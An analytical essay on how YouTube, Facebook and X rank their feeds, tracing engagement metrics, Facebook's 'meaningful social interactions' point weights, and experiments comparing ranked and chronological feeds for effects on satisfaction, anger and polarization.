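On some subjects, YouTube overrides both viewing behaviour and survey answers. Goodrow noted that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. Human evaluators assess a sample of videos, a model extends their judgements to the rest, and YouTube demotes what it classes as borderline misinformation. These demotions do not serve viewers' tastes or, at least directly, the company's viewing figures.

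More recent accounts suggest that recorded behaviour remains central. According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube, explained in 2026 that the system builds a new ranking whenever someone opens the app, using their watch history, the time of day and the device, rather than sending each new video out to an audience. Beaupré also said that subscribers skip 90 per cent of the uploads in their feed. On that figure, a subscription is a poor predictor of what a person will watch on a given day, even though it is a deliberate statement of interest.

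In June 2026 YouTube again scaled back explicit dislikes by removing the dislike button from Shorts, its format for very short videos. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Shorts has a new look that removes distractions and dislikes* (2026), YouTube argued that the button meant different things to different people. That criticism is fair, but viewing time is at least as ambiguous.

### When longer viewing leaves people worse off

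Watch time can mislead even a company that cares only about its viewers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a kind host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a viewer as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the current video, and if the video appeals to it, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the site at all, and the model measures the viewer's welfare by its judgement. It benefits from each video only until it has had enough.

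Four quantities determine what happens. Let v be the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested, and W the value of whatever else the viewer could be doing in that time. After each video, q is the probability that the reflective self wants another. Finally, p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self. On average:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

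net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos the reflective self wanted. The second covers those the viewer watches afterwards because the impulsive self keeps going.

If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the reflective self wants 10 videos on average, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, for a net value of 5. If p is 0.8, the viewer then watches another 0.8/0.2 = 4 videos, each of which wastes time worth 1. The session grows to 14 videos and the net value falls to 1. The table shows some other cases.

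| Case | Videos watched | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks the impulsive self (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| p = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| p = 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| Videos that hold the reflective self's interest longer (p = 0, q = 0.93) | 14 | 7 |

Suppose a platform tests a change that raises p from 0.5 to 0.8. Sessions lengthen from 11 videos to 14, so the test looks like a success, but viewers lose three-quarters of the benefit. A different change, which held their real interest for longer, would also have produced 14-video sessions but left them with a net value of 7. The platform cannot distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

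If the platform keeps raising p, sessions grow longer and its figures improve steadily until the viewer gets no net value from watching. Beyond that point, the viewer's reflective self abruptly quits the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, viewing is always highest at the setting that leaves the viewer with zero net value.

They do not conclude that engagement is always a bad guide. Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, in which case increasing p can leave people better off up to a point, beyond which it does harm. Just as a host needs to know whether the bowl contains chips or salad, a platform needs to know which kind of video it is showing.

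This argument does not involve advertising. The platform in the model tries to make its users happy, but fails because it assumes that what they do shows what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranked a site's content based on the user's own activity would have the same problem. So would some of the filtering agents of the 1990s, which learned partly by watching their users. Giving users control of the software would remove the conflict with the company's revenue, but a filter that learned only from behaviour could still serve its user's impulses.

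The model counts only the reflective self's preferences, which is a debatable choice. People may overstate their more serious tastes, as Netflix suspected when its members gave documentaries high ratings but watched comedies. The model also assumes that viewers can accurately judge what they will get from a visit. Viewers who overestimate this may keep returning even when the net value is negative, so the model is optimistic in that respect. Field experiments are needed to determine how often real feeds behave this way.

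### How far surveys can correct the problem

The natural reply is that YouTube no longer relies on watch time alone. Surveys could distinguish the two 14-video sessions in the table, because viewers would presumably give lower ratings to videos they watched only on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves suggest that even a little extra data of this kind could help a platform learn what sort of content it has.

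Measuring over a longer period may also help. Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that is right, some videos that attract people in the moment reduce their viewing later, and a company that measures for long enough to see this has a commercial reason to show fewer of them.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because viewers rate individual videos in the survey but may regret the whole evening they spent watching. Someone could honestly give four stars to each of 14 videos and still wish they had stopped after 10. Valued watchtime is also still measured in minutes, so a 40-minute video with four stars contributes eight times as much as a 5-minute video with five stars, unless another part of the ranking corrects for length.

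YouTube can check the predicted answers against real answers that it held back, but all of those come from people who responded. The check gives little evidence about how accurate the predictions are for viewers who never respond, and those viewers may be the ones who watch most passively.

Retention is as weak a safeguard here as it was at Netflix. In the model, viewers return whenever the net value is above zero, so none leave when it falls from 5 to 1, though some real viewers would probably leave before it reached zero.

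Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight YouTube gives to satisfaction. Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, disputes YouTube's account and argues that it still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Between July 2020 and May 2021, Mozilla's volunteers reported 3,362 videos that they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that 71 per cent of the reports concerned videos that YouTube had recommended. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because recommendations also account for much of what people watch, and the volunteers had chosen to look for regrettable videos. The reports do show that some people regret watching what the system recommends.

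Viewers can partly correct their recommendations by removing videos from their history or marking a recommendation "Not interested". In a survey of 300 adult users in the United States, reported in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44 per cent did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Most of those who did know had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. These controls change the information used for ranking, but YouTube still decides how much weight to give a viewer's satisfaction relative to watch time.

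## Facebook News Feed: from EdgeRank to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's News Feed began as a way to sort posts from people its users already knew, whereas YouTube chooses mostly among strangers' videos. Facebook's users also wrote the posts, so changing the ranking could alter what they posted as well as what they saw. Partly for that reason, Facebook made one of its biggest changes to the ranking in 2018. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this change because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large collection of internal documents in 2021.

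### From knobs to EdgeRank

Facebook launched News Feed in September 2006 so that people could see what was new without visiting each friend's profile. At first, its staff set the ranking by hand. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* recounts Facebook vice-president Chris Cox's story of sitting in the office with a colleague and "turning knobs", for example to show slightly more photos. They based these changes on what users told them, often in angry e-mails.

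Businesses and clubs began creating their own pages in November 2007, which added to the volume, and Facebook moved to a formula called EdgeRank. An edge was an interaction with a post, such as publishing it, liking it or commenting on it, and each one added to the post's score:

score = sum over all interactions of (affinity × weight × time decay)

Affinity measures how close the viewer is to the person who interacted. Weight depends on the type of interaction, so a comment might count for more than a like. Time decay makes older interactions count for less.

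Suppose Dana's sister posted a photo yesterday (all the numbers here are invented). With an affinity of 0.9, a weight of 3 for a new post and a decay of 0.5, the post adds 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35. An hour ago a close friend of Dana's commented on the photo, which adds 0.8 × 4 × 1 = 3.2, so the photo scores 4.55. An acquaintance has just posted a link, which adds 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6. Ten people Dana barely knows have liked the link, and each like adds 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, so the link scores 1.6. The photo comes first even though it is a day older. But because the formula adds interactions together, enough likes from people Dana barely knows can outweigh a few interactions from people close to her. With 40 such likes, the link would score 4.6 and rank above the photo.

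### Predicting what each person will do

Around 2011 Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. Lars Backstrom, the engineer who ran News Feed ranking, told MarTech that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. By then, a typical user had about 1,500 stories waiting at each visit. For each story, the program estimated the viewer's chances of liking it and of hiding it. Facebook took into account whether people had labelled someone a close friend or an acquaintance, but it mainly tried to infer closeness from behaviour.

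Facebook (2021) explained a later version using an imaginary user called Juan. The program first gathers everything that Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared since his last visit. It adds older posts he has not seen, and posts he has seen that have since started a conversation among his friends. The average person has more than a thousand candidate posts a day. After integrity checks on every post, a simple model cuts the list to about 500. More powerful neural networks score each of these, and a final pass varies the mix so that Juan does not get several videos in a row.

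To score a post, the program predicts the chance that Juan will take each of several actions, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Engagement ranking orders items by the predicted chance or amount of interaction. Suppose Juan has a 30 per cent chance of liking a friend's running video and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it. For an article about the Milky Way, the chances are 10 per cent and 4 per cent. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, the video scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and the article 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. If the weight of a comment is raised to 30, the video scores 0.90 and the article 1.30, so the article comes first even though the predictions about Juan haven't changed.

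In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) describe the aim as creating the most long-term value for people. To measure this, Facebook surveys people about which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and uses the answers when combining its predictions. Neither account gives the weights, which largely determine what "long-term value" means in practice. The leaked documents show how Facebook valued each kind of interaction in 2018.

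### Points for interaction

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less. They had also been writing fewer original posts about their own lives for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal article about the documents, reports that people inside the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Facebook's data scientists never established the cause of the decline but concluded that the spread of video and other professional material was probably part of it.

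That November Facebook decided to judge News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Its staff then had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. Metz reports for CNN, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

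The staff also used experiments, in which some posts had received slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more original posts people would write. The points therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what encouraged them to post, which may differ.

A like earned 1 point, and a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Roughly, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. Accepting an invitation to an event earned 15 points according to Metz, but 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then multiplied the total according to how close the people were, for example by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

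The table applies these points to two invented posts, assuming that interactions between friends count in full.

| Interaction | Points each | Holiday photos | Attack on a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes: 100 | 10 likes: 10 |
| Reaction emojis | 5 | 20 hearts: 100 | 20 angry faces: 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 comments: 90 | 40 comments: 1,200 |
| Significant reshares | 30 | none: 0 | 5 reshares: 150 |
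| Total | | 290 | 1,460 |

The photos have ten times as many likes, but the attack scores five times as many points. Even if everyone who reacted to the attack were a stranger to its writer, the discount for strangers would leave it with 1,460 × 0.3 = 438 points, still above the photos' score. Comments are also scored without regard to their content, so five words of abuse count as much as five words of congratulation.

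Facebook used MSI as a measure of success and ranked the feed to maximise it. Part of the new ranking, "downstream MSI", also favoured posts likely to draw comments or shares further along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rise in someone's feed because it was likely to provoke reactions from people they had never met.

### Facebook's case for the change

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change in January 2018 as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He said research showed that passively consuming media, notably video, was not as good for people as interacting with one another. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more, which he thought would help the business in the long term. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told CNN that the company had been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions. In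 *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018) told users that the ranking used predictions such as how likely they were to comment on a story or share it with a friend.

As Zuckerberg had predicted, time spent on the platform initially fell, according to Hagey and Horwitz. They also report that tests in August 2018 showed the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal note from November 2019 cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018, and also increased revenue. The two reports may refer to different measures, since someone can spend longer in the feed and less time on Facebook overall. If both are right, Facebook's sacrifice was small or short-lived.

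The public case left out the company's worry about falling engagement, although that worry is compatible with concern for users' well-being. An employee in an internal training video said that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them", which is close to Netflix's argument for judging its recommendations by retention. There is some evidence that users benefited. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But the points measured well-being only indirectly, and in repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

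### What publishers, parties and researchers reported

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

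Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, but Facebook's own data partly supported him. An internal memo that November found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when posts about them attracted more negative comments. A check of 13 other popular publishers and websites showed that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This was a correlation, and a shocking story could cause both the clicks and the comments. Still, the memo warned that the incentives Facebook had created would lead some publishers to pursue profit at their audience's expense.

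In April 2019, Facebook researchers collected similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half positive and half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and described themselves as trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers similar things.

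Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices, and politics was becoming more hostile for other reasons. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes could explain much of that rise. The parties' complaints are more persuasive as evidence about incentives, because parties in several countries described much the same pressure, and a formula that gave a substantial comment 30 times as many points as a like would be expected to produce it. Measuring the effect on readers requires experiments that change the ranking of some people's feeds.

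Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Backstrom said people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to limit the damage.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Much of the integrity team's work concerned reshares, where its researchers found misinformation, abuse and violent content "inordinately prevalent". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of posts that had travelled beyond the original poster's friends and followers. The team later concentrated on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for political and health information helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

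Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI. Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for meaningful contact between people, but was now rejecting, or at least limiting, a remedy for its side effects because the remedy might lower MSI.

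Facebook was quicker to compromise when MSI reduced its audience, though a fall in daily users is also much easier to detect than a more hostile public debate. In April 2018 it found that the change was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and more video. The added video was the same kind of professional material that Zuckerberg had said was less good for people.

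At launch, the angry reaction earned 5 points, like every other emoji. Facebook cut this to 1.5 and then, around October 2020, to zero. A planning document shows that staff had hesitated between 0 and 0.5, and had asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". In the table above, cutting the value of angry reactions to zero would reduce the attack's score only from 1,460 to 1,360, because most of its points come from comments. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, but an angry comment of five words could still count in full.

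In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### From friends' posts to recommended videos

By early 2019, Facebook's ranking team had concluded that ranking for "meaningful social interactions" no longer helped increase visits, and that improving the ranking of public content was a better strategy. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, has since filled much of the feed with posts from accounts its users do not follow.

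The best figures come from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a competition case in which the commission accused Meta of keeping an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The United States District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025. Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' content, and 7 per cent on Instagram. Friends' original posts make up less than 15 per cent of Facebook's feed. Another calculation put the figure at 25 per cent, perhaps because it included things that friends had reshared. People now spend most of their time watching video, and the most-used part of Facebook is Reels, which shows short videos by strangers.

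Boasberg attributed this to several causes. People moved their personal news to private messages and group chats, many people's friend lists were out of date, faster phone networks made video easy to watch, and recommendation software improved. Meta was also copying TikTok, which had become a serious rival and whose main feed selects short videos by predicted interest.

Ranking may have contributed to the last of these. In May 2018 a Facebook employee circulated a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, written for Gizmodo. The employee acknowledged that people use Facebook less as soon as it turns ranking off, but argued that ranking had made it easy to accept almost anyone as a friend, because the program would hide the dull ones. In the employee's view, accepting a request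 had come to mean that a user might someday be interested in something the person posted, rather than that the user cared about them. Other employees disagreed.

The Commission argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts, which users say in surveys they want more of. Boasberg rejected this, mainly because friends post less, so Meta has fewer posts to show. He also relied on two experiments. In one, Facebook showed some users 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less, and the time they spent hardly changed. In the other, Instagram withheld Reels from a control group. People who had Reels spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app, opened it over 10 per cent more and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. The District Court concluded that Meta was "giving its customers what they want".

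The first point is convincing, but the experiment with friends' posts cannot show how much people valued them. Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that friends' posts would make people's time more valuable even as they spent less of it, and a test that measures only time would miss that benefit. Reels increased the time people spent, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions may reflect either enjoyment or difficulty in stopping. The increase in visits is better evidence that people wanted Reels, because in that model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But some of those visits may have replaced visits to TikTok.

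Advertising creates a more direct conflict. It brought Meta $161 billion in 2024, and users pay nothing. When Facebook removed all advertisements for a small group of users, those users spent 7 per cent more time on the platform, which suggests that people dislike advertisements, but only mildly. Meta sets the number of advertisements separately for each person, and shows more to people it predicts will not cut back their use much. In Europe, where Meta must offer a version without advertisements for a monthly fee, fewer than 0.01 per cent of users paid for it.

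The Commission has appealed. Meta's reply cited the small share of friends' posts in its defence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

Facebook now uses one system to rank posts from accounts that people follow and another for recommended posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists the main predictions behind the recommendations, starting with how long the viewer will look at a post, followed by whether they will share, click or like it. The list also includes how likely the viewer would be to click "Show more" if offered the choice. Meta does not publish the weights, so the order of the list may not indicate importance.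 But the list does show that viewing time is a factor, though Mosseri said in 2018 that Facebook was overvaluing it.

### AI chats and written requests

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant, along with existing signals such as likes, follows and clicks, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Meta (2025) announced the change in October, when more than a billion people were using the assistant each month. Users cannot opt out, according to The Keyword's *Meta to use AI interactions to personalize ads*, though the change affects only those who use the assistant. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that the revised privacy policy covers people's prompts, the answers they receive, and information that others give the assistant about them.

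A chat has features of both explicit and implicit feedback. People deliberately state what they want, often in more detail than a like could convey, but they do so to get an answer, not to instruct their feed. Someone who asks how to stop spending every evening on a computer game has stated a preference that viewing records could not show. A system that used the conversation only to identify topics might recommend more videos about the game and show advertisements for it.

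In October 2026, Facebook also began letting people describe in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The tool, part of a feature called Your Algorithm, covers both the main feed and Reels, and changes take effect immediately. Users can also add or remove topics in the list of interests Facebook has inferred for them. When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it.

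This is close to the explicit instruction that Maes wanted her agents to accept in 1994, but Meta still holds the profile and sets the objective. European law also gives people a right to a feed that does not use profiling. Neither can fully restore the News Feed of 2006, because people who ask to see more from their friends can only see what those friends still post.

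## What happens when a feed is ranked differently

The time people spend on a feed cannot by itself show that they are getting what they want, although the court that ruled for Meta in 2025 took extra time on Instagram as a sign that they were. Researchers can test this by giving some people a different ranking and measuring other outcomes as well as time. Most have compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the person follows.

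### Whether Twitter users wanted the tweets it chose

In early 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether users wanted to see the tweets this ranking chose. That February they recruited 806 regular users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They then mixed the two sets together and asked participants about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

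The table gives the differences between Twitter's timeline and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets' scores varied. If those scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would move a tweet from the 50th percentile of the chronological timeline to about the 68th.

| Effect of Twitter's ranking | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
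| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking also selected tweets that were more hostile to the party the reader opposed (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that party (0.17). Readers felt slightly happier too (0.12), which suggests that the ranking favoured emotion in general, especially anger.

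The last row is the most relevant to whether engagement ranking gives people what they want. Overall, people wanted the tweets Twitter chose very slightly more than the newest tweets, but they wanted its political choices less. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. On politics, people's stated preference therefore conflicted with their revealed preference, the economists' term for what people's choices suggest they want.

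The chronological timeline drew on the same accounts, so the anger did not come simply from people choosing to follow angry ones. Participants may have enjoyed political fights more than they were willing to admit in a survey. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and judging twenty tweets one at a time is not much like scrolling.

### Ranking by what people say they want

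Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's own ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and its tweets had made readers happier.

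The timeline ranked by stated preference was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. A Democrat would no longer see many of the tweets insulting Democrats but would still see those insulting Republicans. The researchers found no significant difference between this timeline and Twitter's in how readers felt about either party. Ranking by stated preference would therefore make the feed more pleasant, but it wouldn't necessarily make readers fairer to their opponents.

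Earlier research on Facebook had found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a preference that people still hold when they stop to think.

The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other party. This greatly reduced hostile tweets and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. The change is small, but it adds a social goal that the reader did not ask for, so someone else has to decide to include it in the ranking.

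These results come from a simulation with about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. With a larger pool, a platform might find civil tweets from opponents that people would be glad to see.

### Turning the ranking off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people live with a different feed for months, which a one-day survey cannot show. Working with Meta around the 2020 US election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and compared them with users who kept the normal one.

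People with the chronological feed spent about 21 per cent less time on Facebook and 11 per cent less on Instagram. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, the chronological feed showed more untrustworthy content because it doesn't demote sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Meta's ranking does.

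None of this significantly changed people's political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). The estimates were precise enough that an average effect on this hostility much larger than 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely.

But Meta had changed the normal feed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using another set of Meta's data, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in the months after election day. Meta had reversed the measures by March 2021, according to University College Dublin. Guess and colleagues, who did not report the changes, had therefore compared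 the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking.

The two sides disagree about how open Meta had been. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

A rough calculation suggests that the dispute probably reduces the advantage of Facebook's ranking on untrustworthy content without reversing it. Guess and colleagues found that the share of such content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so if the chronological share is 100, the ranked share is about 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked share by 24 per cent for the whole experiment, it would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them, which is still 22 per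 cent below the chronological feed. The true correction could be smaller, since barely half the experiment came after election day. It could also be larger or smaller because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the election itself changed what people posted. The dispute has less bearing on the drop in time spent.

A bigger limitation is that only the participants' feeds changed. Their friends still had the ranked feed, and publishers and parties still wrote for it. If engagement ranking causes harm by encouraging people to write angrier posts, as BuzzFeed and the European parties complained to Facebook, both groups would see those posts, and comparing them would not reveal most of the effect.

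### Turning the ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) noted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that almost everyone in the Meta study had already been using the ranked feed, so the study tested only the effect of leaving it. Because X let users choose either feed, the researchers could test switching in both directions without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent the chronological one.

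Among the people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82 per cent used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed. Their opinions also became more conservative. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their partisanship, hostility to the other party and satisfaction with life did not measurably change.

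People who moved in the opposite direction showed no significant change in any of these opinions, and their engagement fell only slightly. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, which they keep following after they leave it. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

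A chronological feed is hard to treat as a neutral baseline, because someone who turns the ranking off still has a list of accounts that the ranking helped to build. This also weakens the argument that users can simply leave the ranked feed, since switching back to chronological order does not restore the feed they had before.

The results for turning the ranking on come from only about 1,200 people. They had deliberately chosen the chronological feed, so they may respond differently from most users. Most participants reported their own compliance. The political direction of the effect may also be specific to X in 2023, and the effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

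In the same study, news organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one. The share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42 to 52 per cent. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average. Much of what engagement ranking adds is therefore popular entertainment, which people may be happy to see.

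### Demoting hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) tested the effect of moving only hostile political posts in people's X feeds, whereas replacing the whole ranking changes many things at once. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed and sent it to a server, where a large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) gives the example of posts that advocate jailing the other party's supporters. The extension then reordered the feed, which took about three seconds.

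In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days to measure a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Hostile posts had made up about a tenth of what participants saw, and demoting them cut exposure by 91 per cent.

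Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American politics. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible values for the warmer group ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. In short surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4). These differences had disappeared by the final survey, so they were probably brief.

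Facebook's experiment found no such change in three months, and X's ranking produced none in seven weeks. The results are compatible because a chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds other material, whereas the extension removed almost all posts of one kind. It is still unclear whether the effect would last, because the final survey came the day after the experiment. The participants were also partisans who saw at least some politics in their feeds, and they used X on a computer, not a phone.

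Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent, visits, likes or reposts when people saw fewer hostile posts, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46 per cent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 per cent in the control group, and liked 4.15 per cent, compared with 4.96 per cent. These differences could easily be due to chance, but if they were real, a company that judges its feed by engagement would consider them large.

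The researchers chose what to demote. Participants agreed to have their feeds altered, but nobody asked whether they preferred the result, and 74 per cent noticed no effect on their experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a feed can make people less hostile to one another, but weaker evidence of what they want from it.

### What advertisements cost the people who see them

Advertising might make users worse off directly, by filling the feed with things they did not ask for. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly given 0.5 per cent of its users a News Feed without advertisements for as long as they have their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much these users valued Facebook with how much users who see advertisements valued it.

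In the spring of 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. They offered each person a randomly chosen amount, between $5 and $100, to stop using Facebook for a month. They said that some of those who accepted would really be paid, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. More people accepted the larger offers, so the researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the amount that half would refuse. This was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them.

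Chance could easily produce the difference of about 90 cents a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either people mind the advertisements very little, or benefits such as discovering products offset the annoyance.

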